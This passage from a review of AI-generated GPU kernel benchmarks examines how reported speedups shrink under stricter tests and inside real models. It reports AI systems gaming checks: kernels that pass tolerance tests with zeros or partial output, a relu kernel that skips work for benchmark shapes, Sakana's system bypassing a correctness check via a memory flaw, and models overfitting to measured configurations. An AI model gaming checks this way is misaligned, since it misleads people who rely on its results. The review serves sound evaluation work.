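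The same agent achieved much larger speedups over some less well-known expert code. Its kernel for GatedDeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that needs less computation, was up to 4.1× as fast as the one in the open-source library Flash Linear Attention. But its kernel for an operation from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 5% less time than NVIDIA's specialised library.

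### AMD chips and scientific software

Most of this research uses NVIDIA GPUs, but *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on AMD's MI300X. Its 196 problems were of three kinds: replacing PyTorch code with kernels in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA), speeding up existing HIP kernels, and speeding up existing Triton kernels. The best agents achieved geometric mean speedups of 4.64× over eager PyTorch, 3.31× over the existing HIP kernels and 1.31× over the existing Triton kernels. Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models, so they had probably already been tuned.

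The paper's abstract gives higher figures of 6.89×, 6.69× and 2.13×, which are arithmetic means. The best agents on the Triton kernels had mean speedups above 2×, but only about 10% of their kernels were at least twice as fast, because a few very large speedups raised the mean. Kernels that agents wrote from scratch to replace PyTorch code failed more often on input sizes the agents hadn't seen.

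*Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers more than the operations used in AI models. Its 50 problems include scientific simulations and operations on sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. These problems are useful tests because their memory access is less regular and published solutions are less likely to be in the models' training data. On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, the paper's CUDAMaster system outperformed Astra, an earlier group of AI agents, by about 35%, and in several cases it matched or beat NVIDIA's closed libraries.

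CUDAMaster's average speedups are hard to compare with the others. The baselines are teaching examples, reference code or kernels the researchers wrote themselves, and they checked these for correctness but not for speed. The score also gives more weight to larger inputs. If an operation's work grows with the cube of the input size, doubling the size makes a test count eight times as much. This favours kernels with a better algorithm, whose advantage grows with the input.

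### What the newest models achieve

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in these tests, beat expert kernels on average on one small benchmark. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 problems from systems such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention for which experts had found a better algorithm or a better way to move data. Five models had up to 350 turns per problem to write Triton kernels for a B200 GPU.

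The benchmark's scores measure speed relative to the first correct kernel written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On this scale, PyTorch scores 0.056 and the expert kernels score 2.33. Because the scores are geometric means, dividing one by another gives the average speedup of one set of kernels over the other.

| Model | Score | Speedup over PyTorch | Speedup over expert kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
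| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 48× | 1.15× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 25× | 0.59× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 23× | 0.56× |

The other two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored lower and failed to produce a correct kernel for five and four problems respectively.

The speedups over PyTorch are so large partly because the researchers selected problems with inefficient reference code. In one problem, part of an optimiser called Muon, the reference code multiplies by a large rectangular matrix ten times. The expert version does so four times and uses smaller square matrices for more of the work. Agents that found such shortcuts sometimes wrote kernels that ran faster than the hardware limit calculated for the original algorithm. The SOL-ExecBench score doesn't make sense for such kernels and was negative for some very fast ones, so Li and colleagues didn't use it.

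A lack of knowledge of good designs seems to hold the other models back. When the researchers described the experts' methods in words, without any code, Opus 4.8 went from 0.59× to 0.99× the speed of the expert kernels, and Astra went from 1.15× to 1.43×. Astra's lead over the experts may partly reflect tuning for the tested input sizes, which the agents knew in advance. With only 26 problems, a few lucky or unlucky searches could also change the averages noticeably.

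### The same speedups by baseline

The next table collects the main results. The rows cover different problems and chips, so the figures are best compared within each row. All the figures are geometric means, except the AVO ranges and the figures for Kundu and colleagues' single problem.

| Kernels | Over plain PyTorch | Over torch.compile | Over optimised or expert code |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, best of all models, H100 | 2.01× | | |
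| Dai and colleagues' CUDA Agent, H20 | 2.60× | 2.11× | |
| PyTorch's KernelAgent, Level 1, H100 | | 1.56× | |
| Poddar and colleagues' KernelOPT, H200 | | 1.23× | |
| Younesian and colleagues, best agents, MI300X | 4.64× | | 3.31× (HIP), 1.31× (Triton) |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, B200 | 48× | | 1.15× (expert kernels) |
| Kundu and colleagues, mixture of experts, B200 | 291× | | 1.13× (NVIDIA's baseline) |
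| Lin and colleagues, 235 problems, B200 | | | 1.38× (agent-optimised PyTorch) |
| Chen and colleagues' AVO, causal attention, B200 | | | 1.05× to 1.105× (FlashAttention-4), 1.004× to 1.035× (cuDNN) |

Most rows with more than one figure compare the same kernels with different baselines. The exception is the AMD test, which used different problems for each baseline.

Astra's speedup drops from 48× over PyTorch to 1.15× over the expert kernels because, in Li and colleagues' test, the expert kernels are already about 42× as fast as PyTorch. Someone running plain PyTorch would gain the full 48× on these operations by switching to Astra's kernels, but could get most of it by installing the expert kernels.

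The speedup depends more on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves than on whether it counts as "expert". In the AVO tests, AI-written kernels were at most 7% faster than cuDNN's attention kernels, but up to four times as fast as the expert kernel for GatedDeltaNet. Agents can therefore achieve the largest speedups on newer or less common operations, which specialists haven't had time to optimise.

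### What these tests leave out

KernelBench tests only the forward pass on a single GPU, so it leaves out the backward pass and the communication between chips that large training runs need. METR also points out that most of KernelBench's Level 3 architectures date from the mid-2010s. Among newer benchmarks, SOL-ExecBench includes backward passes, and D2K-Bench has some problems that run on several GPUs.

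The tests also don't compare agents with human engineers given the same problem and the same amount of time. An expert library shows what people have achieved so far, often while supporting many input sizes and several chip generations. Chen and colleagues say that cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 took months of manual work on the B200 generation, compared with seven days for the agent. However, the agent could start from the results of that work.

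Finally, the averages usually give every problem equal weight, however little of a real model's running time it takes.

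## How many of these speedups survive stricter tests?

A reported speedup can be too high for four reasons. The kernel may pass the test with wrong output, the baseline may be slower than the code people use in practice, the test inputs may be unusually easy, or the timing may be faulty. Researchers have documented all four problems in tests of AI-written kernels.

### Wrong output that passes

KernelBench uses PyTorch's `allclose` function to compare a new kernel's output with the original's. For 16-bit numbers, a new value ŷ passes if its distance from the correct value y satisfies

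|y − ŷ| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |ŷ|

The first 0.01 does not shrink when the correct values are small. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes any problem whose correct outputs all satisfy |y| ≤ 0.01.

Agarwal and colleagues found four such problems among the first 60 in KernelBench. One is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row sum to one, so they average about 0.0000025. The allowed error is about 4,000 times that average.

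Two kernels in their tests benefited from this. One split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Each row then summed to 384 instead of 1, but each value was only about 0.001, so the errors stayed within the tolerance. This kernel scored 1.741×, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×.

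The researchers investigated the second kernel because a 283× speedup is physically impossible for this operation. The input and output each have 4,096 rows and take up 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Moving both takes at least 3.2 milliseconds at 2 terabytes a second, so a 283× speedup would mean that PyTorch takes about 0.9 seconds for a single softmax. The 1.741× kernel was harder to spot because its speedup was believable.

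KernelBench's anti-cheating program did not flag either kernel because it checks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none. Nobody had trained the model to score well on the test.

Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that don't depend on the size of the numbers. The main one is

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A tensor of zeros now has an error of 1, or 100%, however small the correct values are. They also require the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest correct value. A second check compares the share of the output that the kernel filled with the share of non-zero values in the correct output. A third uses known properties of the operation, such as softmax rows summing to one.

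They write that any one of these checks would have caught both kernels. The second check probably wouldn't have caught the 1.741× kernel, because that kernel seems to have filled the whole output with wrong numbers. The third can also miss errors. A kernel that wrote 1/393,216 everywhere would fill the output and make every row sum to one, but its relative error on KernelBench's inputs would be about 28%. The relative error check is therefore the most important of the three.

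Tightening the tolerance alone helps less. *The FM Agent* (2025) reran other systems' kernels for KernelBench's Level 3 problems as a comparison, and lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. The lower tolerance is still about 25 times the largest correct value in the softmax problem, so a kernel that outputs only zeros would still pass that problem.

That comparison included the AI CUDA Engineer, the best-known early example of a system whose wrong output passed a test. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced it in February 2025 and claimed speedups of 10 to 100× over common PyTorch operations. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the fastest kernels didn't do the required work. Sakana acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the test code, and revised its claims.

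A kernel that writes nothing can appear to return the right answer. This can happen if the test program calculates the correct output first and then frees the memory holding it, because the new kernel may receive the same memory for its own output. *KernelBench-Verified*, by Zhang and colleagues, cites earlier work that lists leaks of this kind among KernelBench's possible weaknesses and estimates that the benchmark overstated correctness at Level 1 by 31%.

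### A baseline that is too slow

In *KernelBench-Verified*, switching on TF32 in PyTorch was enough to eliminate the average speedup of GPT-5.5's Level 2 kernels, as the opening section showed. When Zhang and colleagues combined this faster baseline with stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup across all three levels fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models, and none of them averaged more than 1× at any level. Its kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems.

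The faster baseline mattered most where matrix multiplication takes up much of the time. At Level 2, it caused nearly the entire drop in average speedup, and the stricter tests only lowered the average from 0.88× to 0.85×. At Level 1, the stricter tests alone lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.

Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which KernelBench doesn't measure. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised peak memory use. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash's code stored rearranged copies of a small network's weights to avoid rearranging them later. It used 1.81× as much memory and ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed, because cuBLAS already handles the rearrangement efficiently. Even a faster kernel can slow down a training run if its extra memory use forces the developer to use smaller batches.

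But the 0.88× figure may be too low. When the researchers repeated the test with BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90×, 1.63× and 1.12× at the three levels. They explain that matrix multiplication is faster in BF16, so the smaller operations around it take a larger share of the time and fusing them gives a larger speedup.

This can't explain the whole difference. On one Level 2 problem, GPT-5.5's fused kernels ran at 0.21× PyTorch's speed with TF32 and 1.70× with BF16. The researchers estimate that with TF32 the multiplication takes 0.8 milliseconds and the other operations take 0.15. If fusion meant the other operations took no time, the speedup would be only 1.19×, or 1.38× with their BF16 estimates, which is still below the measured 1.70×. The fused TF32 kernel also took almost five times as long as PyTorch, which would be hard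 to explain if the multiplication ran equally fast in both.

One possible reason is that the generated code did its matrix multiplication without TF32. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalises models that leave this work to cuBLAS, and they regard this as intended. But if those kernels ran with TF32 off while PyTorch ran with it on, turning it on for both would remove part of the measured slowdown.

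However, the baseline is still eager PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues expect torch.compile to be harder to beat at Levels 2 and 3, because it already fuses many of the operations.

### Inputs that are too easy

The largest speedup in *KernelBench-Verified* was 374×, for a relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench draws the inputs from 0 to 1, so there are no negative numbers to replace. GPT-5.5's kernel returns the input unchanged if it has exactly the benchmark's dimensions, and otherwise runs a proper relu kernel.

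To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues used four sets of inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative numbers exposed the relu kernel. The rescaled numbers exposed kernels with poor numerical methods, such as one that calculated a variance by subtracting two almost equal numbers. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

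Testing on different inputs doesn't expose a kernel that skips the calculation if the correct answer never changes. In three Level 2 problems, the answer is always zero. One of them takes the largest number in each row and subtracts the mean of that single number. A kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything is correct on these problems and can score 30× to 200×, so the researchers removed them. But they kept a fixed tolerance, now 0.001, so zeros would still pass the long softmax problem on all four sets of inputs.

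After these corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the kernels' code and both flagged six as suspicious, of which four did cheat. This suggests most of the remaining speedups are genuine, although the reviewers may have missed some cheats.

Tests can also miss errors when the input size happens to suit the kernel. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that calculates the mean of many exponentials. It processes numbers in fixed-size blocks and fills the empty places in the last block with zeros before taking the exponentials. Since e⁰ is 1, each empty place adds 1 to the total. With blocks of 1,024, an input of 1,000 numbers would give a total 24 too large, while an input of 2,048 numbers, which fills two blocks exactly, would give the right answer.

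*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) uses a test set of 26 operations, including ten faulty kernels of the sort a language model might write. All ten passed an `allclose` check on a single shape. A stricter set of tests caught all ten on five types of GPU and raised no false alarms on the 16 correct kernels. The experiment did not measure how often AI agents make such mistakes.

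Younesian and colleagues tested how often kernels fail on new shapes. For each problem in their AMD benchmark, they generated eight input configurations the agents hadn't seen, including prime-numbered dimensions and much larger sizes. The table shows how often the new kernel still worked in cases where the original code did. The ranges cover eight combinations of agent and model.

| Agent's task | Still correct on new inputs |
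|---|---|
| Improve an existing HIP kernel | 93.6–100% |
| Improve an existing Triton kernel | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 59.7–90.3% |

Agents that started with a working kernel usually kept its ability to handle different input sizes, but agents that wrote one from scratch often hard-coded the test sizes. For example, one kernel was 9.6× as fast as PyTorch on the original sizes but had room for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when given 64. Kernels that worked on the new inputs generally kept their speedups. For the Triton kernels, the average speedup changed by less than 10% with every agent.

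Tests on new shapes catch different mistakes from tests on new values. The kernel with the relu shortcut would pass a test on new shapes, because it does the real calculation for those. The kernel with room for 32 rows would pass a test that changed only the values.

Many training runs use the same shapes for weeks, so a kernel that works only for those shapes can still be useful if it stops with an error on any others. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of specialisation, so they left the shapes unchanged. Results on a single shape are much less informative for a service that receives texts of many different lengths.

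### Do agents that iterate do better?

In *KernelBench-Verified*, each model wrote five independent kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. The models saw no compiler errors, test results or profiler data, and couldn't revise their code. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI rightly argues that the results therefore don't directly refute those of CUDA Agent, which revises its kernels over many turns. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect that several rounds of feedback would improve the speedups, but they warn that a model could use feedback to adapt its code to the tests without fixing the underlying fault.

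Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found something similar in a search that rewarded only speed and correctness on known inputs. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, repeatedly revised kernels for scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple M1 Pro chip. The search kept a new version only if it scored better than the old one. Gallego then tested each final kernel on one configuration that the search had never measured.

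Of 53 kernels that had become at least 1.05× as fast as the starting version, 37 also improved on the new configuration and 16 (30%) did not. Of those 16, two gave wrong answers, ten were slower than the starting version, and four ran at about the same speed.

In nine of the 16 cases, the model had tuned the code for the measured configurations and neglected the rest, although the instructions asked for general code. In one cryptographic task, all the measured configurations used the same value for a setting called d. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which made the kernel 8.14× as fast in the search but only 0.90× as fast on the new configuration. Choosing the fastest version in every round was enough to produce this kind of tuning, even though nobody had asked the models to game the test.

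Two of the failures didn't involve such tuning, because the new configuration already ran near the hardware limit and even a better kernel couldn't get faster. But the 30% also leaves out some tuning to the test. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and four kernels passed with code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the hint and repeated the search, this special code disappeared.

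Thirty-seven kernels were successful. On one task, the models found speedups of 4.8× to 27× that persisted after a switch to a completely different number system. So iteration can produce real gains, but tests on the inputs used in the search can't identify which gains are real.

### Faulty timing

When Agarwal and colleagues timed their fastest kernels again, three claimed speedups didn't hold up. They ran the repeat timings in a separate process, cleared the cache before each run and averaged over about 100 runs. They conclude that a single timing inside a test program tends to be too favourable. This makes sense, because a kernel whose first timing happened to be fast is more likely to count as a success.

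Measurement errors can also hide real gains. The researchers retracted one genuine result because of their home-made timing loop. In another case, three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140% because the researchers forgot to give the original and new models the same random starting weights. They found ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, four of them by putting a handwritten kernel, known to be correct, through the whole test.

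For their comparison, the FM Agent researchers increased warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128. Who does the timing also matters. In the AMD benchmark, Younesian and colleagues let agents time their kernels while working, but a separate program times the baseline and the final kernel the same way for every agent.

Some faults appear only occasionally, such as when one thread overwrites numbers that another still needs. To look for these faults, *RESOLVE* (2026) runs a kernel several times on the same input and compares a fingerprint of all the memory after each run, rather than only the output.

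### Correct but slow

A correct kernel can still be slower than the code it would replace. Wang and colleagues tested five AI methods on 176 tasks and six types of NVIDIA GPU. Of the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than eager PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008×. The share of slower kernels ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20, so a result on one GPU doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

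In the same study, AMD's GEAK agent had three rounds to improve its kernels. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but their average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Wang and colleagues conclude that such revision repairs kernels more than it speeds them up. Most of the changes they examined were repairs or had no substantial effect.

But the falling average is weak evidence that the kernels got slower. In the first revision, kernels that had just become correct averaged 1.16×, while those already correct averaged 1.58×. Adding these slower kernels lowers the average even if no kernel loses speed. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.2 and had only three rounds, so the paper's claim that more rounds won't reverse the decline goes too far. Other agents in the previous section made large gains with dozens or hundreds of attempts.

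*Correct but Slow* (Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) examined 22 kernels written in Triton and TileLang, another kernel language. In an extreme case, a TileLang kernel for layer normalisation passed KernelBench's correctness check although it was more than 300 times slower than PyTorch. The main causes of such slowdowns in normalisation kernels, such as adding numbers one after another instead of in parallel, were fixable. Convolutions and large matrix multiplications stayed slower than the library versions even after optimisation.

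Two simple checks together caught every inefficient kernel in the set studied. One compares the kernel's speed with the library version's, and the other compares it with the hardware limit. Neither is enough alone. For example, a slow kernel can look good next to a library version that is also slow.

### Which gains hold up?

The best-tested average speedup in these studies is modest, at roughly 1.09×. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6's kernels for 56 single operations on A100 GPUs. They used their scale-independent checks, repeated the timings, and compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines, two of them compiled. For 22 of the 56 problems (39%), GPT-5.6 had a correct kernel with a confirmed speedup. The median speedup for those 22 was 1.235×, and the largest was 3.057×. The 1.09× average covers all 56 problems and assumes that a user would keep PyTorch's version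 for the other 34.

That figure comes from one benchmark and a model with little chance to revise its work, so a good agent should do better. But when Agarwal and colleagues asked a model to optimise 11 working kernels over two rounds, it sped up none of them. It returned one kernel unchanged even though that kernel was 67 times slower than the baseline.

Large gains on memory-bound operations can also be real. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, that was 8.5× as fast as eager PyTorch and used about half the memory. The kernel passed on all four sets of inputs. It fuses seven PyTorch kernels into one, but torch.compile can fuse such operations too, so a user who already compiles the model would probably gain much less.

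Improvements to existing kernels seem fairly reliable. The best agents in the AMD tests achieved an average speedup of 1.31× over existing Triton kernels, and most of their versions worked equally well on new shapes. The 2.11× speedup over torch.compile that Dai and colleagues report for CUDA Agent is less certain, because the stricter studies didn't retest those kernels. The result could be largely right or partly due to faults like those above.

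Speedups of hundreds of times over PyTorch need an explanation before anyone relies on them. The cause can be legitimate, such as a better algorithm or a PyTorch reference that runs 256 subnetworks one after another. If there is no such cause, the kernel has probably skipped some of the work.

### What a speedup report should state

Diario TI suggests that any claim should give the hardware, baseline, inputs, numerical tolerance, memory use and what was timed. The cases above add a few more items:

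| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software | GPU model, software versions and number format |
| Baseline | The exact code and settings, including TF32 and torch.compile, and the fastest available alternative |
| Inputs | Shapes and values, which of them the agent saw, and results on some it didn't see |
| Correctness | Error relative to the size of the correct output, and the share of the output written |
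| Timing | What the clock covers, the number of warm-up and timed runs, the spread between runs, and who measured |
| Search effort | Model version, number of attempts and the feedback the agent received |
| Averages | Type of average, number of problems, and how failures and slower kernels count |
| Memory | Peak use compared with the baseline |
| Hardware limit | The calculated minimum time, with an explanation for any kernel that beats it |

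The model version needs a date as well. Younesian and colleagues warn that companies keep changing their coding agents, so the same test can give different numbers a few months later.

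## What happens to a kernel's speedup inside a real model?

A kernel can pass every test and beat the fastest baseline, yet hardly change the speed of the model that uses it. The time it saves depends on how much time the old kernel took, which only a profile can show. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs and grouped the GPU kernels by name. They labelled cuBLAS matrix multiplications, FlashAttention and cuDNN convolutions "already optimal". Their addressable group contains operations where a generated kernel has a realistic chance of beating the existing one, such as normalisations, softmax, elementwise operations and table lookups. The remaining kernels mostly copy and rearrange data or, in training, run the optimiser step.

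| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected time saved | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (DeepSeek-R1 version), inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% | 0.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% | 1.20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% | 1.26% |
| DLRM, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | – | – |
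| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | – | – |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% | 8.63% |

The first three rows are transformers, DLRM is a recommendation model, and ResNet-50 recognises images. In the 70B transformer, four cuBLAS kernels take 82.8% of the time. Even if all the model's addressable operations took no time, it would run only 1.10× as fast. The same calculation for DLRM inference gives 2.39×.

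The time that optimisation could reduce is also concentrated in fewer operations outside transformers. Batch normalisation takes 44.5% of a ResNet-50 training step, and a single kernel that fetches and adds up table rows takes 37.4% of DLRM inference. Improving one of these kernels can save more than improving every small operation in a transformer.

### Checking the projections

Agarwal and colleagues didn't put their generated kernels into these models. They estimated the saving as

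time saved = addressable fraction × win rate × (1 − 1/median speedup)

where the win rate is the share of problems with a kernel faster than the best baseline. For KernelBench's single operations, the figures from the previous section are a win rate of 22 in 56 and a median speedup of 1.235×. Recommendation models use different operations, so the researchers wrote 12 new problems for them, called DLRM-Bench. The generated kernels won on five, with a median speedup of 1.552×. For DLRM inference, this gives 0.582 × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.63%.

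The paper also uses these recommender rates in its projections for transformers. This is too generous, because the largest recommender speedup came from fusing several table lookups, and the researchers point out that transformers offer no such opportunity. With the KernelBench rates, the savings fall to between 0.67% and 1.26% (last column of the table), which fits the "roughly 1%" in the paper's abstract better than the paper's own table does.

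The 8.63% is an average over possible outcomes, so any one engineer would probably see a different figure. A new kernel for DLRM's main lookup that is 1.552× as fast saves 13.3% of the inference time by itself, while a failed attempt at that kernel saves nothing.

torch.compile might also recover some of this time without AI, because it already runs embedding lookups about 4× as fast as eager PyTorch. If it achieved the same speedup on the lookup that takes 37.4% of the profiled time, compiling the model would save 28% of the total, over three times the projected gain from AI-written kernels. The lookup would then take 13% of the remaining time, so a better kernel could save less.

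Each profile covers only one batch size and one set of input shapes, and other settings could shift the shares.

### Are matrix multiplication and attention already optimal?

The low projections for transformers assume that nobody can improve the largest kernels, matrix multiplication and attention. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B inference, those kernels take about 80% of the time, so running them in 5% less time would save about 4% of the total. That is more than three times the projected saving from all the addressable operations together. Running them in 1.6% less time would be enough to match that projection.

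Agarwal and colleagues labelled kernels "already optimal" based on which library they came from, without measuring how close each one was to the hardware limit. The AVO agent's attention kernel was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN's on causal attention, which suggests that even heavily tuned kernels can still be made slightly faster. The gains can be much larger for less common shapes and chips.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, recorded what runs on some of Alibaba's inference clusters. These clusters have more than 10,000 accelerators, some of them NVIDIA H20 GPUs and the others a non-NVIDIA chip that the researchers call XPU-A. From 1,303 profiles of about 20 models, they built Atrex-Bench, a benchmark of 30 operations in 440 shapes. Each operation has a weight based on its share of GPU time:

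| Operation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Main attention kernel | 36.1% |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 16-bit | 10.4% |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 8.5% |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 8-bit | 4.7% |
| Attention during text generation | 4.0% |
| The other 25 operations | 36.3% |

The weights add up to 100% over the 30 operations in the benchmark. The shares of all GPU time are therefore somewhat smaller.

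On a single sequence of 65,556 tokens, the production attention kernel from AITER, AMD's library, reached only about 36% of the hardware limit. Each attention head had 72 numbers, an awkward size for the chip's matrix units. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a profiler, a library of reference kernels and notes on the hardware. Claude's kernel reached 42% of the limit and ran 1.17× as fast as the production version. On two other operations, the same setup achieved speedups of 1.27× and 1.31×.

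These speedups would save little of Alibaba's computing time. None of the three operations is among the ten with the largest weights, so each accounts for at most 2.5% of the benchmark's total. Even if the speedups held for every shape, which the researchers didn't test, the three kernels together would save at most 1.5% of that total.

The models did much worse without this help, especially on the operations that take the most time. On the median operation, Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 0.99× the speed of the production kernels and GPT-5.5's at 0.85×. But when operations were weighted by GPU time, Opus 4.7's kernels reached only 5.9% of the hardware limit and GPT-5.5's 10.7%. Opus 4.7 was good at operations limited by memory bandwidth but very poor at those limited by arithmetic, which take up most of the GPU time. The models also had to write the kernels in FlyDSL, which they had hardly seen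 in training, so they might do better in Triton or CUDA.

This weighted score can't be converted into time saved, because it averages fractions of the hardware limit. Suppose two operations take equal time and their production kernels both run at 50% of the limit. New kernels that run at 100% and 10% would raise the average from 50% to 55%. But the first operation would take half as long and the second five times as long, so the job would take 2.75 times as long. An engineer could avoid this by keeping the old kernel for the second operation, and the job would then run 1.33× as fast as it did originally.

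### The same kernel alone and in a service

*Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports isolated and end-to-end measurements for AI-written kernels that two open-source serving systems have adopted. One kernel prepares the bookkeeping data that SGLang needs before each step of text generation. It replaces a series of small operations and runs 4.78× as fast as they did on an NVIDIA H200. In a service running Llama 3.1 8B, the kernel reduced latency by a median of only 0.5% across 24 settings, with results ranging from a 0.35% slowdown to a 1.75% gain.

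Amdahl's law also lets us estimate how much of the latency the bookkeeping took. A 4.78× speedup saves 79% of an operation's time, so a total saving of 0.5% implies a share of about 0.7%. No kernel for this operation could have saved more than that.

The other kernel chooses which experts process each token in a mixture-of-experts model. In isolation, it was only 1.36× as fast as the old code in LMDeploy, the second serving system, a much smaller speedup than the first kernel's. But it gave the larger end-to-end gain, raising the throughput of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1.85 to 3.00%. If the isolated speedup held inside the service, this operation must have taken about 7 to 11% of the running time with the old code.

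Both results are close to what Amdahl's law predicts. Other changes are harder to predict because they affect more than the kernel's own running time. In *VibeServe* (2026), agents modified SGLang to serve Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on AMD's MI250. Several changes each fused two kernels and raised throughput by 6–7%. A larger kernel that handles both expert selection and the expert layers raised it by another 13%, from 673 to 761 tokens a second. It also cut the number of kernels per step from 868 to 458, which reduced the time spent launching them.

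The agents also tried some bigger changes in small separate benchmarks first. These changes did not speed up the whole service.

### Cache, memory and phase

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a kernel that passes isolated tests can fail in a model. In one case, an agent's convolution kernel for an image-recognition model was considerably faster than the original when timed alone, but the model ran more slowly with it installed.

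The isolated test used new random inputs, which the kernel had to load from main memory. In the model, the previous layer had just written the kernel's inputs, so they were still in the cache. The new kernel's memory-access pattern helped only when the data came from main memory.

Clearing the cache before every test run makes timings more consistent, but it can favour the wrong kernel if the inputs are normally in the cache when the model runs. In an invented example, the old kernel takes 60 microseconds with its inputs in the cache and another 40 to load them from main memory, while the new one takes 70 and another 10. An isolated test that clears the cache measures 100 microseconds for the old kernel and 80 for the new one, a speedup of 1.25×. Inside the model, where the inputs are already in the cache, the times are 60 and 70, so the new kernel is slower.

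A second kernel read past the end of its input. In the isolated test, the memory just after the input happened to belong to the same program, so the read returned a value without causing an error. A full model arranges its memory differently, so the same read can reach an address the program isn't allowed to access. The GPU then reports an error, and the program can crash.

The third problem arises because language models answer a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it produces one token at a time and reads stored data about the earlier tokens from the KV cache. An attention kernel written for many tokens at once may not work for a single token, in which case the model falls back to the old code during decode.

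Zeng and colleagues measured a 2.40× speedup on an A100 for a prefill attention kernel in Llama. If a request spends 0.2 seconds on prefill and 1.8 seconds on decode, and attention takes 30% of each phase, the kernel saves 0.035 seconds, or 1.8% of the total. The same speedup in both phases would save 17.5%. With a long prompt and a short answer, prefill would take a larger share of the time, so the kernel would save more.

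The LLM4LLM system is designed to prevent such failures by starting from the program the user wants to speed up. It profiles that program, saves real inputs from the slowest parts and treats prefill and decode as separate tasks where necessary. A new kernel stays in the model only if the outputs are still correct and latency falls by at least a set amount.

### What a 6.98× average contains

With this system, Zeng and colleagues sped up all ten of the language models they tested. Compared with eager PyTorch, the geometric mean speedup for complete inference runs was 3.91× on an A100 and 6.98× on an H100. Their results for individual models show how much the gain depends on the type of model:

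| Models | Speedup on A100 | Speedup on H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four transformers (Qwen3 and Llama 2) | 2.17× | 2.53× |
| Four Mamba models | 11× | 17× |
| Two RecurrentGemma models | 1.51× | 9.0× |
| All ten | 3.91× | 6.98× |

Mamba models carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Eager PyTorch seems to run them very inefficiently. The Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights took 959 milliseconds on the A100 and 1,446 milliseconds on the much faster H100, so the GPU's speed can't have been the main limit. The time probably went into launching a long series of small kernels, which fusion largely avoids.

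The libraries mamba_ssm and causal-conv1d already provide expert kernels for Mamba. Zeng and colleagues compared their kernels with these libraries and with FlashAttention, but published the results only as graphs. They write that their attention kernels are competitive in several settings and slower than the expert versions in others. Their Mamba kernels come close to the expert ones or beat them in several settings. A user who has already installed the expert kernels would therefore probably see little of the 11× or 17× speedup.

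A large isolated speedup shrank inside the complete RecurrentGemma models. On the A100, a new kernel for their main recurrent operation was 6.85× as fast when tested alone on inputs from the model. The complete model with 2 billion weights ran 1.83× as fast, and the one with 9 billion ran 1.24× as fast. If this kernel accounts for the entire gain, the operation originally took about 53% of the smaller model's running time and 23% of the larger one's.

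All of these tests used a single GPU. A service that splits a model across several GPUs, or handles many users' requests at once, adds communication and waiting that could reduce the gains.

### Optimising the whole service

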